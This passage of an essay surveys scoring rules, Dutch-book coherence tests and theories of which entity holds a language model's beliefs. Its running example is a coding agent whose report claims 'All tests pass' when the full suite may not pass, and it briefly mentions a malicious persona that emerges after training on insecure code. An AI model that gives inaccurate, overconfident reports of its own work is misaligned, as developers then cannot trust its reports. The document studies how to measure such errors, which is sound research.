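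How finely a report is divided into claims matters more. Suppose the coding agent had attached a credence of 0.9 to each of the four claims in its report. If "all tests" means the full suite, only the last claim, "All tests pass", is false. The Brier scores are then 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.21. Counting the three claims about the repair as one gives scores of 0.01 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.41. The mean nearly doubles although no credence has changed. If "all tests" means the tests that the agent ran, the last claim is true and the mean is 0.01 either way.

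A world-level log score would make some of this counting unnecessary. If an agent gives each of the three claims about the repair a credence of 0.9, its credence that all three are true could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. If it treats the claims as independent, that credence is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the log score for getting all three right is −0.32. If it thinks the claims are either all true or all false, the credence is 0.9 and the score is −0.11, the same as for one claim. Repeating a claim would not change the score, because the probability of "A and A" is the probability of A.

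This follows from the laws of probability, so it neither requires a judgement about lumping nor measures lumping. Two separate facts also count once if the agent is sure that neither could hold without the other.

### What separate scores miss

Paleka and colleagues use a simple game to show what happens when a hidden cause links many events. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. If it is heads, each of N further coins has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and if it is tails, each has a 1/3 chance. Considered alone, each further coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, so an honest forecaster who has to state all the probabilities in advance says 1/2 every time. A gambler who bets that the hidden coin landed heads always says 2/3, and one who bets on tails always says 1/3.

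| Forecast for each toss | Expected log score per toss if the hidden coin is heads | If it is tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 |

Before anyone knows the hidden result, the honest forecaster has the best expected score, since each gambler averages about −0.75 over the two cases. The scoring rule is therefore still proper. But with enough tosses, one of the gamblers will almost certainly win. Paleka and colleagues worry that a leaderboard would favour models that gamble. A model forecasting the events of 2025 from September 2024 could assume one winner of the American presidential election and answer every related question accordingly. It would then have a good chance of beating a model that weighed both possibilities. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess cannot decide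 the result.

Another remedy is to let forecasters say how the events are linked. Suppose a fourth forecaster gives a probability to every possible sequence of tosses, by averaging the probabilities that the two gamblers would give it. That average is at least half of the luckier gambler's probability. The joint forecast's log score is therefore at most log 2, or 0.69, below the winner's, however many tosses there are. Over 100 tosses, the winning gambler expects about −63.7, the joint forecaster no worse than −64.3, and the honest forecaster who gave separate probabilities −69.3. The joint forecaster doesn't know the hidden result either, but gets credit for knowing that the tosses tend to agree. (Any two of them match with probability 5/9.)

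The results of software tests often depend on hidden common causes. If twenty tests use one database and it is down, they may all fail. An agent that gives each test a 0.9 chance of passing has not said whether it expects one or two scattered failures or sees a small chance that all twenty will fail together. A developer deciding whether to release the program would want to know which of these the agent expects.

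A world-level Brier score is hard to obtain because it requires a credence in every world, and twenty yes-or-no questions already make 2^20 = 1,048,576 worlds. The log score requires only the probability assigned to the actual world. A grader can get this by asking the twenty questions in order and revealing each answer before asking the next. In the coin game, the joint forecaster would say 1/2 for heads on the first toss and, if it landed heads, 5/9 for heads on the second.

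This procedure also has drawbacks. If a model's credences are inconsistent, its total score can depend on the order of the questions. One confident mistake can also outweigh nineteen good forecasts. Scoring each proposition separately shows which question the model got wrong, and little is lost if the questions are unrelated. If a few connections between questions matter, a grader might add questions about them, such as "Will both of these tests fail?"

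### Weighting propositions by importance

A developer may care much more about the test suite than about which file the agent changed. Even an unweighted average Brier score gives some questions more influence than others. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but gives 50% to each of the others averages about 0.125. A forecaster who gives 5% to each rare event but lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better.

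Multiplying each proposition's score by a fixed weight keeps a proper rule proper, because the weight does not affect which report has the best expected score. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, argues that fixed weights are not enough, because how much a truth matters often depends on what else is true. For example, Lyndon Johnson nearly lost an election to the Senate. If he had lost, the same facts about his childhood would be true but less important.

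Levinstein proved that such weights conflict with standard assumptions about scoring. A rule cannot be proper if it gives a proposition different weights in worlds where its truth value is the same, and also adds up separate scores for separate propositions, always rewards credences closer to the truth, and varies smoothly with the credence. The proof compares two probability distributions. Let X be true in two worlds but matter more in one of them. The second distribution shifts a little probability from the world where X matters less to the one where it matters more. Both distributions give X the same probability, so a proper rule must favour the same credence in X under both. But the average weight on X when it is true is higher under the second distribution, so the expected score favours a higher credence.

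None of this work mentions lumping, but the theorem bears on it. Suppose a grader gives three claims about a single edit a third of the usual weight each, so that together they count once, and gives them full weight if they describe separate edits. The weights then depend on what happened. Take an agent that gives 0.6 to "I changed auth.py" being true as part of a single edit, 0.2 to its being true as a separate edit, and 0.2 to its being false. Its credence in the claim is 0.8. Its best report is the expected weight of the worlds where the claim is true, divided by the expected weight of all the worlds:

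(0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67

Merging true claims according to what actually happened may be fair when a grader only counts them, but when the agent also states credences, it gives the agent an incentive to understate its confidence. To keep the scoring rule proper, the grader could group the claims in advance, for instance by asking which ones would describe the same fact if the report were true in the most natural way.

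*A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance* (Janda, 2023) offers a way around the theorem and illustrates the problem with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember an earlier awakening. If we add her Brier scores over her awakenings, she minimises the expected total with a credence of 1/3 in heads, although the coin is fair. Her credence counts twice if the coin lands tails, just as separate edits would make the agent's claims count more.

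Janda's solution is to adjust a credence before scoring it. In the example above, the rule would turn the agent's honest report of 0.8 into 0.67 and then apply the varying weights, so an honest report would again have the best expected score. This is consistent with Levinstein's theorem because the part of the rule that is weighted is no longer proper by itself. But Janda defines the adjustment relative to a given probability function. To apply it to an agent, a grader would already have to know the agent's probabilities, including its probability that there was only one edit. That may be acceptable in a theory of what makes credences valuable, but it makes the rule little help in finding out what an agent's credences are.

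### Closeness to the truth

Suppose ten tests fail. An agent that is certain nine failed seems closer to the truth than one that is certain only one did. A score over all propositions does not reflect this. For any two different worlds, half of all propositions contain both or neither, so each false world agrees with the actual one on exactly half of them. The agent that is certain only one test failed is wrong about whether at least five failed, but right that the number is one or ten.

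Giving more weight to selected propositions can restore the difference. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, suggests that for quantities, such as the number of planets, we should favour propositions like "there are at least k". Dunn recommends weights that reflect the interests of the forecaster or the grader. In one of his examples, it will be both rainy and windy. A forecaster gives this a credence of 0.1 and gives 0.3 to each of the other three combinations. She then learns that it will not be both dry and calm, and redistributes that credence among the remaining combinations in proportion to their current credences. Her credence in the truth rises to 0.14, but her credences in rain without wind and wind without rain each rise to 0.43.

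| What the grader scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "It will be rainy" | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Brier score for "It will be windy" | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Brier score for "It will be rainy if and only if it is windy" | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Brier score over the four worlds | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Log score over the four worlds | −2.30 | −1.95 |

Fallis and Lewis, whose argument Dunn discusses, hold that ruling out a false hypothesis in this way should always count as an improvement. That favours applying the log score to worlds. Dunn replies that true evidence can mislead, since learning one truth might make someone nearly certain of two falsehoods about other matters. In the weather example, he thinks the verdict should depend on whether the forecaster cares about rain and wind separately or about whether they occur together.

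Oddie argues in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that no choice of weights is adequate. He requires that moving all the credence in a set of false worlds to the one closest to the truth never make a forecaster less accurate, and he proves that no proper rule satisfies this. Suppose there are three planets, and one person is certain that there are four while another gives two and four a credence of 0.5 each. All their credence is one planet away from the truth, but the Brier penalty on the "at least" propositions is 1 for the certain person and 0.5 for the other. Dunn and Schoenfield accept this result and reject Oddie's requirement, because they think spreading credence among falsehoods is better than committing to one of them.

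Schoenfield instead requires only that credences closer to the truth be more accurate when everything else is equal, and shows that proper rules can satisfy this for some natural ways of measuring distance between worlds. A later proof extends the result to every space of worlds, and Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, also defends combining the two standards. But "everything else" has to include how evenly a person spreads credence over the false propositions that matter. Suppose there are three planets, and someone gives credence 0.91 to there being one, 0.05 to two, 0.03 to four and 0.01 to five. Swapping the credences in two and five moves some credence further from the truth, yet improves the score on the "at least" propositions from 1.75 to 1.68.

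I think the replies succeed against Oddie's requirement, but they leave graders with more to decide.

Giving extra credit for a nearly correct count of failures makes sense for a developer planning a day of repairs, but not for one who only needs to know whether anything failed.

### Training with different proper rules

Every proper rule favours the same honest report. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of rule still matters when training a forecaster. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule between runs. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. A program scored these against what had happened, and training made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average for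 that question.

They used the spherical score and two rules from the beta family in addition to the Brier and log scores. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 0.5. They then tested the models on 965 new questions. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
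|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

All five rules improved the forecasts, but Beta(8,8) left the model almost as badly calibrated as before. Properness determines which report is best in expectation, but not how strongly a limited number of training steps pushes the model towards that report from different starting points.

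The small differences between log and Brier training are less certain. The Brier-trained model had a very slightly better Brier score in the main comparison, but when Turtel and colleagues repeated both runs with three random seeds, the log-trained models did slightly better on average (0.1651 against 0.1662, where lower is better). They found a more stable difference in the sources of error. Brier training produced forecasts that carried more information about the outcomes, while log training produced forecasts with less bias and less random variation. The experiment used one model and one set of training settings, and the Brier-trained model in the main comparison wrote answers more than twice as long as the log-trained one, so the scoring rule may not fully explain the differences.

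### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

Language models are already trained with a log score. Their basic training increases the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that came next. A text arrives one token at a time, so these scores add up to the log of the probability of the whole text, just as log 0.5 and log 0.6 add up to log 0.3. Because the rule is proper, the model does best by matching how often each continuation occurs.

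But this training scores predictions of which words will appear. Suppose 95% of the session reports in the training data end with "All tests pass", while the full suite passes in only 70% of those sessions. A model that had learned the reports perfectly would give the sentence a probability of 0.95, which is correct as a forecast of the text but much too high as a credence that the tests pass. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms would not solve this, because the problem would remain even if there were only one way to say that all tests pass.

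The probability a model states for an event is different from the probability that the model will state it. Suppose a model asked about the full test suite writes "0.7" with probability 0.4 and "0.6" with probability 0.35. The numbers 0.7 and 0.6 are forecasts about the tests, while 0.4 and 0.35 are the chances that the model will write them. Turtel and colleagues scored the number the model wrote, so their training rewarded forecasts of events. A grader can also treat the token probability of "Yes" as a forecast and score it against outcomes. That forecast may score well, but training on text alone doesn't guarantee it.

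Stated probabilities vary from one sample to the next, so the grader still has to choose whether to score each answer or combine them first. Turtel and colleagues asked each question five times. For the Brier-trained model, scoring each answer separately gave an average Brier score of 0.165, and scoring the median of each question's five answers gave 0.161.

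## Testing whether a model's credences fit together

A scoring rule can grade a credence only after the outcome is known, but researchers can detect some mistakes earlier. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to "the full suite passes" and 0.5 to "some test fails". Exactly one of these is true, so the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. A set of credences is coherent if some probability distribution over possible worlds yields all of them, and researchers can check this without running the tests.

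### Bets that always win

We can treat each credence as a price. Suppose an agent with credence p in an event will buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. If its credences in two claims add up to 1.10 and exactly one of the claims must be true, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each claim, collect $1.10, and later pay out exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

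Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any finite list of events, a forecaster's credences are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them, meaning no set of bets at the odds they imply that guarantees the bettor a profit. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) stresses that the theorem works in both directions. If there is no Dutch book, some probability distribution fits all the credences, so no further test of the same numbers could show that they are incoherent. Checking for a Dutch book requires only the credences and the logical relations between the events.

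Incoherence reduces accuracy as well as exposing an agent to a guaranteed loss of money, so it matters even for language models, which do not usually bet. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) show this in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* for any continuous proper scoring rule that adds up separate scores for separate events. For every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible world, and no coherent forecast can be outscored in this way. Suppose one agent gives 0.95 to the full test suite passing and 0.55 to the unit tests passing, which is incoherent because the unit tests are part of the full suite. Another agent gives 0.6 and 0.9, which is coherent. The table shows their total Brier scores, where lower is better.

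| What happens | Incoherent agent (0.95 and 0.55) | Coherent agent (0.6 and 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| The full suite passes | 0.205 | 0.170 |
| The unit tests pass, but something else fails | 1.105 | 0.370 |
| A unit test fails | 1.205 | 1.170 |

The theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast scores better than the incoherent one. A coherent agent that gave 0 to both claims would score 2 if the full suite passed, far worse than the incoherent agent's 0.205.

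### The largest guaranteed profit

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the incoherence of a set of credences by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

1. List the events E_1, …, E_n and the model's credence p_i in each.
2. Find the atoms, each of which specifies, for every event, whether it happens. "The full suite passes" and "the unit tests pass" have three atoms rather than four, because the full suite cannot pass if a unit test fails.
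3. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in atom j, and 0 otherwise. A stake of b_i on event i costs b_i p_i and pays b_i if the event happens, so the bettor gains b_i(M_ij − p_i) in atom j. A negative stake is a bet against the event.
4. Choose the stakes that make the gain in the worst atom as large as possible, while keeping their total size to at most 1:

max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), subject to Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

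The stakes are limited because otherwise a bettor who could guarantee any profit could double it by doubling every bet. The problem in step 4 is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The largest guaranteed profit is zero if the credences are coherent and positive if they are not.

The same number measures the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. If π is a probability distribution over the atoms, the largest guaranteed profit equals

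min_π max_i |Σ_j M_ij π_j − p_i|

This is the smallest d such that changing each credence by at most d can make the credences coherent. To see why the two numbers are equal, imagine an opponent who chooses π to minimize the bettor's average gain. If the bettor chooses first, the opponent can do no better than to put all the probability on the atom that is worst for the bettor, so the bettor's best result is the same as before. By the minimax theorem, it is also the same if the opponent chooses first. The bettor then puts the whole stake on the event whose credence is furthest from its probability under π, and gains exactly that difference.

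Andrews and Sarkar illustrate this with forecasts of a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. A model gave a credence of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two credences sum to 0.7833, so the third is too high by 0.0334. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps 0.0334/3, or about 0.011. Raising each of the first two credences by that amount and lowering the third by the same amount would make the three fit together.

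### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

In a September 2026 study, Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days from late 2025, each a single stock on a single date. The model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divided the next day's return into four ranges, or atoms, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain ones. The model answered a question about each event in a separate session, without seeing its other answers, as if different users had asked.

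For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average guaranteed profit was 0.0021 per unit of stake. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could explain no more than 0.00005. The model had seemed particularly coherent in early trials, which was one reason for using it in most of the study, and it was the most coherent of the 15 models tested. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of 0.1994, almost a hundred times as large. On average, making its 14 credences coherent would have required changing at least one of them by about 0.2.

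The models' average Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily stock returns are hard to predict, which limits how much a good forecaster can outperform others, but a forecaster can be coherent even when the market is unpredictable. The two measures still ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Linking the questions increased incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, such as whether stock A would land in its lowest range and stock B in its highest, the average profit rose by 0.0024. Some increase was expected, because having more events to bet on can never lower the bettor's profit. They therefore compared sets of eight questions, each containing the four ranges for one stock and four combinations with another stock. In the linked sets, the four combinations made up one of the ranges, so their credences had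 to add up to the credence in that range. In the other sets, the combinations were spread across the ranges, so no such equation applied. Average profit was about 0.001 higher in the linked sets, or 0.002 higher when the combinations joined two days instead of two stocks.

Irrelevant details could increase incoherence about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way," and most of the seven notes they tried made the model less coherent. The two with the largest effect were an expression of optimism and a remark that the writer knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. If such a remark pulls every answer towards 0.7, the credences in an event and its complement will add up to more than 1.

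Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. But the incoherence almost disappeared when the model received all 14 questions at once. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, likewise found far fewer violations when models answered related questions in one dialogue instead of in separate chats. Someone who attributes beliefs to single instances could therefore say that the original procedure measured one credence from each of 14 believers, and so did not show that any one of them was incoherent.

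### A world only as fine as the questions

A profit of zero means some probability distribution over the atoms fits the answers. The questions about one stock on one day have only four atoms, and each contains countless complete worlds that can differ in everything except the range of the return. A model with coherent answers to these questions might still be incoherent about two stocks, which have 16 atoms, or about one stock over four days, which has 256.

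Asking more questions can expose incoherence only if the questions are logically connected. If a grader asks only whether all tests pass, every answer is coherent. Adding "some test fails" creates no new atoms but makes incoherence possible, because the two credences must now add up to 1. Adding "the agent changed auth.py" doubles the number of atoms but places no new limit on the credences, because the change is logically independent of the test results.

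The grader also has to decide which outcomes are possible. A deterministic test has only one result consistent with the code, the test and the computer's rules. If the grader counted only that result as possible, a credence of 0.8 that the test passes would be incoherent. To allow an agent to be uncertain about a test it has not run, the grader has to include outcomes that the code rules out. Similarly, if auth.py and login.py are two names for one file, giving different credences to the same claim about each is incoherent only if the grader excludes outcomes in which they are separate files.

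### Checking a few claims at a time

Many tests look at small groups of related questions. Fluri and colleagues found GPT-4 inconsistent even about a claim and its negation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended that work in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten rules and asking a model each question separately. The table gives five of the rules, with results for questions from prediction markets. A violation counts as a failure if it is at least as serious as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The last column shows the correlation across forecasters between the size of the violations and the Brier score.

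| Rule | Failures by o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024 | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Two wordings of one question get the same credence | 56% | 0.57 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 0.51 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 |

Violations of the rule about conditional probabilities also correlated with forecasting error (0.71) on a second set of questions, generated from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlation was −0.36, so the forecasters that did worse on negation were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and they note that some of the correlation may arise because better models are better at both forecasting and consistency.

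They also measured violations differently from Andrews and Sarkar. If a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the total differs from 1 by 0.1. The same is true if it gives 0.89 and 0.01. Andrews and Sarkar's measure assigns each violation a profit of 0.05. Paleka and colleagues base theirs on the log score, which makes the second violation more than five times as large as the first. This is reasonable if the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%, as it would for the risk of losing a database.

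*Beyond Calibration*, by Li, He and Li (2026), tests whether the credences of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, obey the laws of probability. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. Some questions asked whether a given label applied, and others asked whether it did not. Jev's credences in these two answers should add up to 1, and their sum was off by 0.064 on average. Its credences in the three labels, asked about separately, should also add up to 1, but they added up to 1.14. Jev gave each label about 0.047 too much, and that error enters the sum for a pair once but the sum for all three labels three times.

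Li and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. They first used its token probabilities for "yes" and "no". The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model stated its probabilities in writing, the average error was only 0.122, and the sums tended to be too high rather than too low. Some of the measured incoherence therefore comes from the elicitation method.

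### When every pair fits but the whole does not

Credences can be coherent within every small group of claims and still be incoherent as a whole. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells a story by the mathematician Ernst Specker that shows how. A seer asks each of his daughter's suitors to predict which of three closed boxes contain gems. Each suitor then opens two boxes that he predicted were both full or both empty, and always finds exactly one gem. Yet with three boxes, at least two must be full or at least two must be empty.

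(Liang and colleagues use the story to introduce some strange features of quantum physics. Only its logic matters here.)

Suppose a forecaster is 50% confident that box A contains a gem, 50% confident for each of boxes B and C, and certain that each pair of boxes contains exactly one gem. The credences about any two boxes fit together, because the gem could be equally likely to be in either. But at most two of the three statements about pairs can be true. A bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on each statement for $1, with each ticket paying $1 if its statement is true. The bettor collects $3 and pays out at most $2, which guarantees a profit of at least $1 on the $3 staked. The nearest coherent forecast keeps the credence of 0.5 for each box and lowers the credence in each statement about a pair from 1 to 2/3.

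Credences are locally coherent if those in each small group fit together, and globally coherent if they all do. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a hierarchy between the two. At level k, a bettor may combine bets on up to k claims if a listed rule of inference connects them. At level 2, the bettor can exploit inconsistent credences in a claim and its negation, or in two wordings of the same claim. At level 3, the bettor can also exploit inconsistent credences in a conjunction and its parts, or in three claims such as "A is older than B", "B is older than C" and "A is older than C". The largest guaranteed profit never falls from one level to the next, and a bettor who may combine any number of claims can exploit every kind of incoherence. In Specker's story, betting on two of the statements about pairs guarantees no profit, because any two can be true together.

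Local tests take much less computation than the full test. Twenty claims form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, but over a million atoms if the claims are logically independent. Deciding whether an arbitrary set of credences is globally coherent is NP-complete, which means that no known method can settle the hardest cases quickly as the number of claims grows. Andrews and Sarkar could run the full test because their questions had at most 256 atoms.

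Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with limited computing power, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level, and defines degrees of understanding accordingly. The conclusion doesn't follow, because keeping one's own credences coherent can be much easier than checking someone else's. A forecaster could imagine a hundred possible worlds and give each claim a credence equal to the share of those worlds in which it is true. These credences would be coherent at every level, though it would be hard to choose worlds that make them accurate.

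### Whether a group of claims is a situation

None of these studies uses situations or lumping, but a small group of linked claims resembles a situation because it settles some questions and leaves the rest open. For example, a local test of claims about boxes A and B leaves out box C, as does a situation containing only A and B.

But actual situations cannot conflict the way credences can. On Kratzer's account, each situation is part of exactly one world. If the situations containing A and B, B and C, and A and C all belong to the same world, at least one of the three situations contains two gems or none. A forecaster's credences about the three pairs need not assume the same world, so each can be reasonable alone even though no world fits them all.

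An atom also differs from a situation, which can leave out parts of the world such as the office door. The atom in which only the unit tests pass contains every complete world where that happens, and the door is open in some of those worlds and closed in others.

The linear program also doesn't detect lumping. In the coding agent's session, "I fixed the login bug" lumps "I added a null check". If the agent gave the first claim 0.9 and the second 0.2, its credences would still be coherent, because it could have fixed the bug another way. They would become incoherent only if the grader used what happened in the session to exclude every outcome with a different fix, and the test would then no longer be purely logical.

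### Coherent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. That person's credences all come from one imagined world, so no set of questions could reveal an inconsistency. The coding agent would be equally coherent if it gave a credence of 1 to each claim in its report and 0 to each negation. But if "all tests" means the full suite, it would also be certain of something false.

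Coherent credences can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues note that a model would pass all their tests if it gave 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negated label, whatever the item was. A model that always answered 0.5 would likewise pass most tests of negation and paraphrase.

Extreme confidence can also hide incoherence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared questions that take two steps to answer with easier versions that supply the answer to the first step. A model should be at least as confident about the easier version. A Qwen model broke this rule only 4.9% of the time when they asked it to state its confidence, mainly because it was almost certain of nearly everything. It broke the rule 31% of the time when they instead measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. Matta and colleagues acknowledge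 that the higher rate could mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that agreement between samples measures them poorly.

Dragonevskiy found something similar in Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Bettors could make almost no profit from a typical group of questions in a single format. But the models were nearly certain about most claims, so some of their apparent coherence came from overconfidence.

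Training a model to be coherent can make its answers less accurate. Dragonevskiy trained a small Qwen model on true and false statements, with an added penalty for the profit that a level-2 bettor could make. The typical profit from a claim and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on simple reasoning questions fell to chance. Some credences had collapsed to 0.5, and others had become extreme and consistent but unrelated to the truth. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known. In ten new runs, the profit stayed close to zero and only one run clearly degraded. The models classified 85% of new factual claims correctly, compared with 83% for models trained without either penalty.

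## Whether a belief belongs to one conversation or to the whole model

Two developers, in separate conversations, ask the same model whether a certain library function can ever return a missing value. One asks a terse technical question, and the model answers no. The other asks in a chatty message, and the model answers yes. The function and the model's weights are the same in both conversations. If the whole model has a single belief about the function, at least one answer misreports it. If each conversation has its own believer, the two believers may disagree, as two people might.

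Wilder raises this problem in a blog post about models that adopt different characters. The model may be a platform that simulates several agents, each with its own beliefs, or it may be a single agent with underlying beliefs. In the second case, conflicting answers could show that the agent is incoherent.

### Candidates for the believer

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, survey the entities that might hold a model's beliefs. One is the trained model, the function that its weights define. They report that Chalmers rejects it because it is an abstract object that need not run anywhere, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one character. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree about the last point. As interpretationists, they look for something whose behaviour can be predicted well from a fairly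 simple set of beliefs and desires. They think single instances of the model fit this description, since these tend to be helpful, honest and harmless while also pursuing whatever goals the prompt gives them.

An instance is not a particular computer, because a service may send successive messages in one conversation to different data centres, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, retells Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which we naturally think of as one cart even though it also runs on machines around the world.

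A service can also switch to a different model halfway through a conversation, so Chalmers goes further and attributes beliefs to the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. Beckmann and Butlin object that too little survives the switch. As a model processes each token, it stores signals that it uses to process later ones. A different model cannot use these signals, so it has to reread the transcript and compute its own. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would have those words but not the plan to end with "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit". The new model could still learn of the coding agent's edit to auth.py, because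 the transcript records it.

Jonathan Birch considers a much smaller unit, the forward pass, which is one run of the network that produces the probabilities for one token. He thinks successive passes have too little in common for any subject to persist through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that signals stored from earlier passes richly connect them to later ones. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 of these signals from the previous hundred tokens, each made up of 128 numbers. Birch was asking what could be conscious. A forward pass is an even less promising candidate for belief, because a model needs several passes to write even a short sentence such as "All tests pass."

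Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates for the believer, both based on personas. One is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active. The other is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears. They summarise work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and found that a few dimensions accounted for most of the internal differences between the roles. In one model, four dimensions explained 70%. The helpful assistant seems to be a stable region in this space, and so does a malicious character that models can adopt after training on data no worse than insecure code.

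A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that stored signals from a model's earlier turns help a persona last through a conversation. Qwen 3 32B had been led into describing itself as a "ghost in the machine". They shifted these signals towards the assistant character without changing the text. When they asked the model who it was, it gave the ghost answer all ten times without the edit and called itself a language model all ten times with it.

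Suppose one user credibly tells a model that a software release went out yesterday, and another user credibly tells it in a separate conversation that the release was cancelled. The model acts as the helpful assistant both times. Attributing beliefs to each conversation then has different consequences from attributing them to the whole model.

| Believer | Does one believer hold both views? | If the service switches models mid-conversation |
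|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes | A new believer takes over |
| Instance | No | A new believer takes over |
| Thread | No | The same believer continues |
| Persona within one instance | No | A new believer takes over |
| Persona across a model's conversations | Yes | A new believer takes over |
| Forward pass | No | Every token has a new believer anyway |

Beckmann and Butlin take three of these seriously, the instance and the two kinds of persona, but each has a drawback. An instance can change character so completely that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts its behavior. If a change of persona creates a new believer, that believer starts with access to everything its predecessor thought. And a persona spread across conversations can believe both that the release went out and that it didn't, with nothing to reconcile the two beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person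 who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison seems weak, because a person who changes their mind normally remembers the earlier view or has lost it, whereas the persona's two beliefs remain active at the same time.

### Fragments and questions

Philosophers already had accounts of people whose answers conflict. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, so on Hintikka's account Lewis believed everything. Lewis said instead that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each of them consistent, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions. Robert Stalnaker made a similar proposal.

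Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo turn the idea into a table that lists the information a person can use for each task. Someone may fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but immediately recognize that "dreamt" is one. The information is available to them only for the second task. A table for the model in the opening example would have one row for terse questions and another for chatty ones.

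Fragments can accommodate almost any answers a model gives. If every new prompt may have its own row, the table records what the model said but predicts nothing. A defender of fragments therefore has to say in advance which prompts draw on the same fragment, such as all terse technical questions, and then find that answers to some of them predict answers to the rest.

Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek relate belief to questions. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer, so "Which of these three tests pass?" divides them into eight. Having a belief about the question means ruling out some of these groups. On Hoek's version, anyone who believes an answer to a large question also believes the parts of that answer, so an agent that thinks all three tests pass thinks the first one does. But an agent may not have combined its answers to separate questions, so it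 can know what the code says and what a test checks without having worked out that the test will fail.

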